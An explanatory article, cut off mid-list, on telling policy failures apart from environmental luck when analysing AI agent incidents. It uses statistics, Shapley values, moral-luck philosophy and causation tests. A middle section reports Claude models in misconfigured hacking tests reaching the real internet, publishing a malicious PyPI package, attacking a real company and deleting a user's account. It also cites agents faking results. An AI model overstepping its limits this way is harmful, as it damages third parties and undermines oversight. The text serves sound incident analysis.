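# Separating policy failures from environmental bad luck in the analysis of AI agent incidents

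## How an agent run works and why blame for its failures is disputed

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, over many steps to carry out a task. Agents write software, look things up, fill in forms and, in security tests, try to break into computers. When an agent fails or does damage, somebody has to work out why. The model may be disposed to act badly in similar situations. It may also have made an unusual choice that it would rarely repeat, received a false result from a broken tool, or followed a badly worded instruction. Researchers call the task of identifying the cause failure attribution. It matters because different causes need different fixes, and because a bad disposition stays with the model when people use it elsewhere, while a broken tool does not.

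### From instruction to final check

A run starts with general instructions written by a developer and a task added by a user. Both go into the model's context, which is everything the model can take into account when it produces its next output. The model usually writes some reasoning and then an action, in most cases a tool call, which is a short structured request to run a command or open a page. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software around it, called the harness, executes the request and adds the result to the context as an observation. The model then produces its next action from the longer context, and the cycle repeats until it submits an answer, gives up, or runs out of time or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). At the end, a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded.

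An agent's environment is everything it acts on or receives results from, including files, networks, websites and people. The trajectory is the full record of the run, in order. In a long run, the context no longer contains the whole trajectory, because its size is limited and harnesses make room by compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter version. One of the runs described below went through two compactions in about 1,880 actions, so towards the end the model was working from a shortened record of the earlier part of the run.

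Given a context, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so, indirectly, to every possible next action. This distribution over actions is the policy, and it means the same context can lead to different actions. At step $t$, the harness draws an action $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the contents of the context, and the environment returns an observation. Adding the action and the observation to the context gives $h_{t+1}$.

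How much the draws vary depends partly on a setting called the sampling temperature, $T$. The model gives each candidate token a score $z_i$, and the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidates have scores 2 apart, the model picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5, and 73% at 2. Strictly, then, the same model at two temperatures has two policies. Small probabilities also add up over a long run. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance at every step would occur at least once in about 85% of runs of 1,880 actions if the steps were independent. In practice they seldom are, since each action changes the context for the next.

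### Where a failure can enter

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to delete duplicate invoices from a shared drive, and the final check reports that an original is missing. At least five explanations fit:

- The policy: in situations like this the model routinely deletes files with similar names without opening them.
- The sample: the model compares the files in 98 runs out of 100, and this was one of the other two.
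- A tool or the infrastructure: the comparison tool reported two different files as identical, and the model acted sensibly on the report.
- The instruction: the manager meant exact copies, and the agent took a corrected invoice with the same number to be a duplicate. A careful temp might have done the same.
- The grader: the invoice is where it should be, and the checking script looked in the wrong folder.

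Reading the trajectory settles some of these disputes. Comparing the files, for example, often reveals a wrong tool result. But if the model deleted a file it had not opened, one run is not enough to tell whether this was a habit or a fluke. The causes can also combine, as when the tool reports a false match and the model skips a quick check that would have caught it.

### Four incidents in one company's tests

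A series of accidents in the summer of 2026 brought this technical problem to public attention. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. It disclosed three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth, from January, surfaced in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers all four. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

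All four were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret string, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built all the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber-misuse filters that Anthropic includes in its released products. There were seven runs in all, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

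Claude Mythos 5 was given the task of hacking a fictional company. Within about 30 actions, it used credentials from inside the task to reach the real internet. It soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that doing this to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that this internet was simulated. It spent most of the run trying to get an account, and for a while it looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that firm's live database.

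An internal research model of roughly the same ability lost its target midway through its run because the environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model got onto the public internet while searching for the target, ran tests to check whether it was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, assumed neighbouring machines belonged to other contestants, tried to break into several and got into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

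Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked it instead. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but continued as though the company were part of the exercise. It downloaded user records, deleted an account, and stopped when the company's system no longer responded. The same mistake occurred in four runs, of which this was the most aggressive.

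An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a version saved partway through training) disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. This made the task impossible, and the model tried to abort it. The abort command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times over the rest of the run. It also found a way out to the internet, took administrator control of a third party's machine, which it described as part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. The run ended when its token budget ran out.

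These four accounts include nearly every failure source on the list. The network was open, contrary to the prompt. A target machine disappeared when a timer ran out, and an exit did not work. But the models responded to these faults differently. One stopped when it saw a real company's name, and another deleted a real user's account. In the Opus 4.6 run, the boundary between agent and environment is blurred because the model caused the fault that made its task impossible.

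### Two verdicts in six weeks

In its first assessment, in July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", alignment being the fit between how a model behaves and what its developers intend. Anthropic argued that it had told the models they were offline, and that test environments often include realistic detail, so a realistic target is not clearly a real one. The models therefore assumed, "arguably reasonably", that what they found was simulated, and their task was to attack simulated systems. Fortune (2026) accurately reported that Anthropic considered this more of an operational failure than an alignment failure, but omitted the company's caveat that no perfectly sharp line separates the two. Anthropic had also criticised how far Mythos 5 went, whatever the model believed about its environment.

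That argument depends heavily on a claim about what the models believed, and the evidence for that claim was mostly what they wrote in their reasoning. It also doesn't apply very well to Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was real.

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two alignment problems to the operational one: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment confirmed both, using repeated sampling from points in the trajectories, a closer reading of the models' reasoning and an inspection of their internal activity. The models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they had been reckless. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

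The new verdict did not cancel the old one. Anthropic still names the configuration error as the proximate cause and thinks that the incidents would not have happened on a properly sealed network. It found no sign of a model pursuing goals beyond its assigned task or trying to evade oversight. What changed is that a second failure now stands beside the first, and with it the order of concern. In July the company singled out the Opus 4.7 case for the most serious impact, several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September it was most worried by Mythos 5. Ranking incidents by damage and ranking them by what they suggest about the model gave different answers. (The Opus 4.6 case has had only a preliminary look, so its place in either ranking is provisional.)

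The two diagnoses also lead to different work. For the operational failure, Anthropic asked its outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to confirm that the challenge can be solved, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false. These steps leave the model unchanged. For the alignment failure, Anthropic went back to its training process and concluded that it had made a mistake with Mythos 5 by leaving out a set of training tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 are production models, so a flaw in their policies could matter well outside a misconfigured test, although Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

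Outside experts divide along similar lines. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* collected their views after a separate incident, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 and other models internet access and some of them went beyond the intended scope. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind such events. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, attributed the problem to the models, because agents from several developers keep taking unauthorised routes when those look useful, even though the companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's description fits an exercise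 that can only be solved by leaving the permitted area, but it is harder to apply to some of the institute's runs, in which agents went beyond the scope although they could have completed the task as intended.

Everything known so far about the four Anthropic incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in where the blame falls. The company has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR had been asking for this kind of inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it had documented 44 cases of agents from major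 developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results, and it wanted outside researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. No verdict appears to have been published as of early December 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how far AI speeds up the company's research, not about the incidents.

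Within six weeks, the company reached two verdicts on the same seven runs on a misconfigured network, although the facts of what the models did hardly changed in between. It was still unclear what would happen in runs that had not taken place, including whether the same model would do the same thing from the same point, and what would have had to be different in the network, the prompt or the model for it to stop.

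## What counts as a policy failure and what counts as luck

A model that faces the same situation twice may act differently, so a single run is only one sample of its behavior. A definition of policy failure therefore has to refer to the policy, meaning how likely the model is to take each action, and to the situations in which people will use the model. What happened in one run is evidence about the policy but isn't part of the definition.

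Let $f_\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails in situation $s$, where a situation includes the instructions, the tools and the odds that something goes wrong with them. Somebody has to choose a reference set $S$ of situations that the agent ought to handle, and to give each one a weight $w(s)$, with the weights adding up to 1. The policy's failure rate is then

$$F(\pi) = \sum_{s \in S} w(s)\, f_\pi(s)$$

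A policy failure is a failure that the policy produces at a rate above some acceptable level $\tau$, which depends on the stakes. A rate of one run in fifty might be tolerable for misfiled invoices but far too high for deleted accounts.

Luck is the gap between an outcome and its expectation. Let $Y$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, let $E$ stand for the environment's draws (whether a tool works today, what a website returns), and let $\mathbb{E}[\cdot]$ mean an average. The gap splits in two:

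$$Y - \mathbb{E}[Y] = \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E] - \mathbb{E}[Y]\big) + \big(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid E]\big)$$

The first bracket is environmental luck, or how far this environment moved the risk of failure from its usual level. The second is sampling luck, or what the sampled actions added once the environment was fixed. Since 1 means failure, positive numbers are bad luck.

$E$ must not depend on what the agent does, or the effects of the agent's own actions could be counted as bad luck. One way to ensure this is to treat $E$ as a complete list, fixed in advance, of how the environment would respond to anything the agent might try. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) treats chance in games this way, giving every chance event a value even if play never reaches it. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint that knocked out its own target did not have an unlucky environment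 in this sense.

### A tool that breaks in one run out of ten

Suppose an agent's tools break in 10% of its runs, and the agent fails 2% of the time when they work and 60% of the time when they break. Its expected failure rate is then $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 7.8\%$. There are four kinds of run, depending on whether the tools work and whether the agent succeeds. In each, adding the two kinds of luck to the expected rate gives the outcome, which is 0 for success and 100 for failure.

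| Run | Share of runs | Expected | Environmental luck | Sampling luck | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools work, agent succeeds | 88.2% | 7.8 | −5.8 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Tools work, agent fails | 1.8% | 7.8 | −5.8 | +98.0 | 100 |
| Tools break, agent succeeds | 4.0% | 7.8 | +52.2 | −60.0 | 0 |
| Tools break, agent fails | 6.0% | 7.8 | +52.2 | +40.0 | 100 |

A failure with broken tools is partly bad environmental luck and partly a bad draw, because the same agent gets through four such runs in ten. To see how much each kind of luck matters over many runs, one squares the gaps and averages them, which gives what statisticians call the law of total variance:

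$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid E)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the risk of failure varies with the environment, after averaging over the agent's own draws. The second measures how much outcomes still vary when the environment stays the same. Here the total is 0.0719, of which 0.0303 (42%) comes from the environment and 0.0416 (58%) from the agent's draws.

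These numbers measure how unpredictable an agent's results are, not how bad they are. An agent that fails every run has zero variance, even though all of its failures are due to its policy rather than luck.

The first term can also be tiny when chance matters a great deal. Cloud and Laber applied the formula to about 150,000 hands of poker played against the program DeepStack, and for most of the human players the cards alone explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in winnings per hand. They explain that the term captures only the average effect of the cards, and misses both the players' own randomness and its interaction with the deal. Suppose one of two copies of a file is corrupt, at random, and an agent opens one of them at random. The agent has a 50% chance of failing whichever copy is corrupt, so the environment's term is exactly zero and all the variance is assigned to the agent's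 draws. But which file was corrupt affected the outcome just as much as which file the agent picked. The second term is therefore better read as sampling luck plus any interaction between sampling and the environment.

Estimating the two terms requires repeated runs in a controlled environment. *ContractBench* (2026), an agent benchmark with expiring data and rate limits, replaces the real clock with a virtual one and fixes every random element, so the first term, the environment's contribution, is zero by construction. Three runs of the same model could still disagree. Eight tasks produced most of the disagreement, and 25 others gave practically the same result every time. The disagreement came from the agent's strategy, which varied when time or requests were running short.

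They had also set the temperature to 0, which in theory makes the model always choose its top-scoring token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports the same leftover randomness. Across ten full evaluations of each agent, scores differed between identical set-ups at temperature 0, and they always varied at least as much as at a higher temperature. Given those figures, a gain of three percentage points on a single evaluation could be pure chance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute such variation to causes like rounding errors that change with the load on the server. It seems best to count this noise as part of the policy, since anyone who uses the model gets it too.

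Repeating runs with nothing held fixed mixes all the sources of variation together. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and split the variance in results into a part between questions and a part within them. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, 70% of the variance was within questions. That figure includes the model's random sampling, but also slow servers, rate limits and an inconsistent grader, and the team counted timeouts as wrong answers. It shows that a single run is unreliable, but it doesn't separate variation caused by the agent from variation caused by its environment or the grading.

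### Two repairs that add up to too much

If engineers repair the tools in the example so that they never break, the agent's failure rate drops from 7.8% to 2%, a reduction of 5.8 points. If they instead leave the tools alone and switch to an agent that is no better with working tools but fails only 5% of the runs with broken ones, the rate drops to 2.3%, a reduction of 5.5 points. The two reductions add up to 11.3 points, which is more than the original failure rate.

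The causes interact because most of these failures need both a broken tool and an agent that copes badly with it. Fixing either one prevents the failure, so each fix gets full credit. It can therefore be correct to attribute a loss of 5.8 points to the faults and a loss of 5.5 to the policy. Similarly, Anthropic concluded that a sealed network would have prevented the harm in its incidents, and that a more careful model probably would have too.

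Sometimes people do want shares that add up. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture, provides them. One adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, notes how much each adds when it comes in, and takes the average. For a set $N$ of $n$ causes, with $v(C)$ the failure rate when only the causes in $C$ are present, the share of cause $i$ is

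$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

This is easier than it looks when there are only two causes. The baseline is the sturdy agent with tools that always work, which fails 2.0% of the time, leaving an excess of 5.8 percentage points to divide between the causes.

- Faults first: the rate rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, so the faults add 0.3. Putting the fragile agent back takes it to 7.8%, so the policy adds 5.5.
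- Policy first: the fragile agent with working tools still fails 2.0%, so the policy adds nothing. Bringing in the faults takes the rate to 7.8%, and they add 5.8.

The faults' share is the average of 0.3 and 5.8, or 3.05 points. The policy's is the average of 5.5 and 0, or 2.75.

The split between policy and faults depends on which agent is used as the standard, so it is less objective than it looks. If the best available replacement failed 30% of runs with broken tools instead of 5%, the same 5.8 points would divide into 4.3 for the faults and 1.5 for the policy, even though the agent under review had not changed. The shares also don't show how much a repair would save. Fixing the tools saves 5.8 points with the present agent and 0.3 with the replacement that fails 5% of runs, but the share assigned to the faults is 3.05. Shapley values are useful for dividing a cost among parties, but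 the raw savings are more useful for deciding what to fix.

### Choosing the reference set

The 7.8% depends on both the agent and a judgement that tools break in one run out of ten. If the test rig is unusually unreliable and tools break in only 1% of real runs, the same agent fails 2.6% of the time. If the infrastructure is terrible and tools break in half the runs, it fails 31% of the time. With an acceptable failure rate of 5%, the agent has no policy failure in the first setting and a serious one in the second.

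Older fields of engineering also have to make this choice. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how aviation, nuclear power and other industries define reliability, and found that they demand, among other things, stable performance across the "full operational envelope". Aviation regulators, for instance, require tests of sensors at extreme temperatures and under vibration. But people have to decide where the envelope ends. They can't measure it, because the limit depends on what the product is for and what its makers are prepared to take responsibility for.

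Whether the Anthropic incidents count as policy failures depends heavily on the reference set. The models were instructed to attack, had no cyber-misuse filters and had received false information about the network. If the reference set is ordinary customer use, such runs hardly belong in it, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely there. If it is authorised security testing, including tests that somebody has set up wrongly, these runs are close to typical. It seems reasonable to judge a model against the second set, because people want these models for security testing and misconfiguration is common. Someone who rejects that set can accept every fact about the incidents and still deny that there was a policy failure.

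### Should an agent answer only for what it controls?

It can seem unfair to count broken-tool runs against an agent at all. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. An assessment of an agent should depend only on what the agent controls.
2. The agent does not control whether its tools break.
3. So an agent whose tools broke should not get a worse assessment than an identical one whose tools worked.
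4. So evaluators should leave runs with broken tools out of the agent's record.

Premise 1 is an old idea in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls it the Control Principle and gives the example of someone who steps on your toes. You stop blaming her when you learn that she was pushed. Premise 3 follows from the principle with almost no change in wording.

Thomas Nagel (1979) argues in *Moral Luck* that almost nothing people judge each other for is fully under their control. A driver who has neglected his brakes blames himself slightly if nothing happens and terribly if he hits a child who runs into the road, though he had no control over the child. Philosophers call this resultant luck. A concentration camp officer might never have hurt anyone in a Germany without the Nazis, which is an example of circumstantial luck. Nagel adds luck in one's temperament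 and in the earlier causes that determine what one does. He thought that if we set aside everything due to luck, there would be almost nothing left of the person to judge.

The conclusion follows even more quickly for a language model, because training settled all its dispositions and it chose none of them. If premise 1 holds without exception, there is nothing about a model to assess. That is a good reason to think premise 1 is wrong for this purpose. Premise 1 is about blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates judgements of blame from judgements of character. People who investigate an agent mostly want to know what it will do next and what needs fixing, which is much closer to a judgement of character. So a better test than control is whether the cause belongs to the policy and will carry over to the model's next task. That test excludes the child in the road but counts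 the neglected brakes. It also counts a model's trained dispositions, however unlucky the model was to get them.

Circumstantial luck is harder to deal with. Some philosophers want to judge people by what they would have done in other circumstances. Michael Zimmerman holds that someone who would have collaborated, but happened to move to Argentina, is responsible for less than an actual collaborator but is just as blameworthy. Critics reply that many claims about what a person would freely have done are neither true nor false. This objection has less force for a model, because researchers can put the model in those other circumstances, or something close to them, and count how often it fails. An objection from Nathan Hanna applies better to models. He imagines Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia, never acquired the traits needed to resist tyranny, and would collaborate if she ever met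 it. Hanna doesn't think she is as culpable as a real collaborator. Similarly, every model presumably fails badly in some bizarre situation that nobody will ever put it in. The reference set excludes such situations, because a definition of policy failure that counted them would apply to every model.

Step 4 of the argument doesn't follow from step 3. The agent doesn't control the fault, but its policy determines how it responds, such as by retrying, checking the result another way, or stopping to ask. Leaving out the broken-tool runs gives both agents in the example a failure rate of 2% and hides the only difference between them. Excluding runs this way can also change which agent ranks higher, as discussed in the section on benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues count robustness to faults as part of an agent's reliability. They inject faults and divide the agent's success rate with faults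 by its rate without them. In a test where every run had a fault, the fragile agent would score 40/98, or 0.41, and the sturdy one 95/98, or 0.97. In their own experiments, most of the 15 models did well on this measure, and the models differed more in how they handled reworded instructions than in how they handled technical faults.

Some faults would defeat any agent, as a defender of the control argument can point out. If a tool returns a plausible false answer that the agent has no way to check, the failure isn't evidence about the agent. This limits how much of the failure rate we can attribute to the policy. In the example, the fragile agent fails 60% of runs with broken tools, but even the sturdy agent fails 5%, so only the 55-point difference should be attributed to the fragile agent's policy. The control argument still supports the fairly modest conclusion that an agent shouldn't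 be marked down because a fault occurred. But it should be marked down for handling the fault worse than a good agent would have.

Deciding whether an incident was a policy failure or bad luck doesn't settle what anyone owes the victims. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to feel something a bystander wouldn't, and perhaps to want to make amends. Similarly, a company whose agent damages a stranger's server through environmental bad luck may still owe the stranger a phone call and a repair, even if the agent's policy was fine.

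### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Reviewers of an incident nearly always know how it ended, and this distorts their judgement. In the first experiment in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the odds in both cases, so the outcome gave them no new information about the decision. Across all matched pairs of cases, they rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and higher after a failure 9% of the time.

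Baron and Hershey tested the heart-surgery cases on only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect of 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The effect appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count (0.64). The change of design probably explains part of the increase, because Baron and Hershey's students saw both endings, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Someone investigating a real incident sees one ending, like the participants in the replication. One precaution is to have some reviewers rate the agent's actions from a record that stops before the damage appears.

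Outcomes can be legitimate evidence, though. Baron and Hershey point out that if you don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Similarly, drawing cards tells you about a deck only if you don't already know its composition, and reviewers usually don't know an agent's policy. Suppose a reviewer thinks the agent is equally likely to be the fragile one or the sturdy one. One failure with broken tools raises the probability that it is the fragile one to $0.60/(0.60+0.05)$, about 92%. A failure with working tools leaves it at 50%, because both agents fail 2% of the time in that case. So a bad outcome is informative when the candidate policies differ in how often they produce it. Events after the agent's last relevant action, such as who downloads a malicious package, are not further evidence about its policy if the agent could neither foresee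 nor influence them.

### Harmful dispositions that do no harm

Investigators are least likely to look at the third row of the table, the agent that succeeds with broken tools, even though it had a 60% chance of failing in those runs. For the reviewer who couldn't tell the two agents apart, the success lowers the probability that this is the fragile one to about 30%. Nagel gives a similar example of a drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement. He is just as reckless as one who kills somebody, but he reproaches himself much less, and the law treats him more leniently.

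Part of the Mythos 5 incident may be luck of this sort, if Anthropic is right that only security firms installed the malicious package. If ordinary developers had installed it first, the policy would have been the same, but the damage could have been much worse.

Good luck in circumstances is more common and harder to notice. An agent that would attack a real company under some conditions leaves a clean record if it never meets those conditions. Even if it does meet them, a clean record does not rule out the behaviour. If an agent does something harmful on average once in 1,000 relevant runs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 of them. As a rule of thumb, $n$ runs without an event are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about $3/n$, which is 0.3% for 1,000 runs. But if only 100 of the runs contained the kind of fault that triggers the behaviour, the limit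 for those situations is 3%.

The remedy is to count an agent's violations rather than the damage they cause. Rabanser and colleagues record every violation of a constraint, such as exposing personal data, whether or not any harm is visible, and score severity separately. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

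### How game researchers take the luck out

Poker researchers had to deal with luck early, because humans play slowly and random cards make results noisy. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days. They won by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reduces the effect of luck on a poker player's measured results. It estimates the player's prospects before and after each card is dealt, then subtracts any gain from the player's result or adds back any loss. As long as the odds of each card are known, these corrections average out to zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't favour any player. Better estimates remove more noise. An earlier method corrected only for the cards, but AIVAT also corrects for the player's own choices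 when its strategy is known. This matters because good poker players randomise. AIVAT also averages over the hidden cards the player might have held, since an opponent who can't see them would have acted the same way.

In no-limit Texas hold'em, this method cut the standard deviation of results by 68%, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. The card corrections alone cut it by 18%. In a toy version of poker, with nearly perfect estimates, the method cut the standard deviation by more than 99%. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), the evaluations of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus both used it.

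AIVAT can also correct the results of the agent with the unreliable tools. When the tools break, the expected failure rate rises from 7.8% to 60%, so the correction is −52.2 points, which is the environmental luck in the table with its sign reversed. Correcting every run this way removes the 42% of the variance that comes from the environment. A second correction for the agent's own draws would remove the rest, and every run would then score 7.8, the policy's expected result in the chosen setting. However, AIVAT needs the odds of every chance event, and while these can be calculated from the deck in poker, nobody knows the odds that a security firm's scanner will leak its credentials.

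Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, face a related problem: they need to know which actions deserve credit for a result. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat chance as a second player called nature, and prove that the total reward $G$ of one run breaks down exactly into

$$G = V^\pi(s_0) + \sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(A_t + \gamma B_t\big)$$

Here $V^\pi(s_0)$ is the average reward the policy earns from the starting point, $A_t$ is how much better or worse than average the agent's action at step $t$ was, $B_t$ is the same for the environment's response, and $\gamma$ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. The paper calls the $A$ terms skill and the $B$ terms luck. The label "skill" is misleading in an incident review. If the actions come from the policy itself, the $A$ terms average zero by definition, so in one run they measure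 sampling luck. $V^\pi(s_0)$ measures the policy's quality, but it can't be determined from a single run.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) also uses Shapley values, in this case to divide credit among an agent's actions in a small test world. An early choice leads either to a branch where the last of 100 actions decides the reward, or to one where none of the agent's later actions affect the reward. The method correctly gave the last action no credit on the second branch. Learning from these credits beat every alternative tested when rewards were very noisy, but had no advantage when there was no noise.

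*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) contains the idea that applies most directly to incidents. In its example, Alice is new in town and plays football with children she has never met. She plays poorly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. A standard learning method compares the win with the even chance Alice could have expected beforehand, and so reinforces everything she did, including her mistakes. The paper's method compares the win with the result one would expect knowing how good Megan is. Since a win was likely with Megan on the team, Alice's actions get almost no credit.

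Using hindsight like this is safe only if the information $\Phi$ that goes into the comparison is independent of the agent's action $A_t$, given what the agent had seen up to then. Megan's talent meets this condition because Alice had no effect on it. The fact that Alice gave the ball away just before half-time does not, because allowing for it would excuse the mistake we are trying to judge. When the condition holds, the estimate stays correct on average and is no noisier than the standard one.

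In an incident review, an investigator can make allowances for a misfortune only when judging steps that did not cause it. The internal research model at Anthropic lost its target because a timer shut the machine down after 24 hours. The timer was there regardless of what the model did, so it is fair to compare the model's behavior with what a good agent would have done without a target. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint lost its target because it gave the machine a conflicting address. The same comparison is fair for the steps after the address change, but applying it to the change itself would excuse the mistake.

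## Which step caused the failure

An investigator has to know which steps caused a misfortune in order to make allowances for it only at the other steps. This is hard in a run of 1,880 actions, even with a complete record, partly because "caused" has more than one reasonable meaning.

### The but-for test and the decisive step

The standard test in law is the but-for test: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Researchers apply it to agents one step at a time. The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failed run into a success. Let $\tau$ be the failed trajectory, and let $\tau_{t \leftarrow a'}$ be a run that repeats it up to step $t$, takes a corrected action $a'$ there, and then continues freely. With $Y = 1$ for failure, as before, the decisive step is

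$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Y(\tau_{t \leftarrow a'}) = 0\,\}$$

This definition needs a limit on what counts as a correction. If supplying the finished answer counted, doing so at step 1 would fix every failed run, and step 1 would always be the decisive step. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a minimal repair that does not reveal the full solution. This leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever writes the repair.

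The agent also samples its later actions again after the correction, so the same correction can work in one continuation and fail in another. "Would have succeeded" then has to mean something like "would have succeeded in most continuations", and which step counts as decisive can depend on the success rate required.

### Where the test goes wrong

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice. At step 1 it copies the supplier's old bank account number, and at step 2 it types the wrong amount. Either mistake is enough to make the payment fail, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Correcting only one would not prevent the failure, so by the but-for test neither mistake caused it, which can't be right.

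Letting the agent continue freely after we correct step 1 changes the answer, but the verdict on step 1 then depends on how often the agent mistypes amounts at step 2, which isn't very satisfying. Step 1 is decisive if the wrong amount was a fluke, because the agent will usually type the right one after the correction, but not if the agent nearly always mistypes amounts.

Now suppose the amount was right, but before paying, the agent opened an email containing the new account number and ignored it. Correcting either the copying or the reading would have sent the payment to the right account. Under the definition, the copying counts as the cause because it came first, though many reviewers would put more weight on the moment when the agent had the right number in front of it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that early errors may not matter if a capable agent repairs them later. The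 same error can therefore make a weak agent fail but not a strong one. For this reason, the paper introduces a test set in which every injected error leads to failure.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, instead look for the first action after which the goal can no longer be reached. In the payment example, that action is sending the money, not copying the number. They call this the decisive step too, but "point of no return" is a clearer name, because correcting an earlier step would often have prevented it.

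Some steps look harmless and only make failure more likely. Say an agent summarises a long email thread and leaves out the line that requires a second signature on large payments. 60% of runs fail with that summary, compared with 10% with a complete one. Of 100 runs with the poor summary, 60 fail and about 10 would have failed anyway, so the missing line made the difference in at least 50 of the 60. Nobody can tell from the transcripts which ones those are. Correcting the summary and rerunning once doesn't show it either, even if the rerun succeeds, because 40% of runs succeed with the poor summary.

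### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of causation that copes with overdetermination. It describes a situation with variables and with equations that determine how each variable depends on the others. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- Both the event and the outcome happened.
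- Under some permitted contingency, the outcome depends on the event in the but-for sense.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. (Dropping a lit cigarette can be a cause of a fire, but dropping a cigarette and sneezing can't.)

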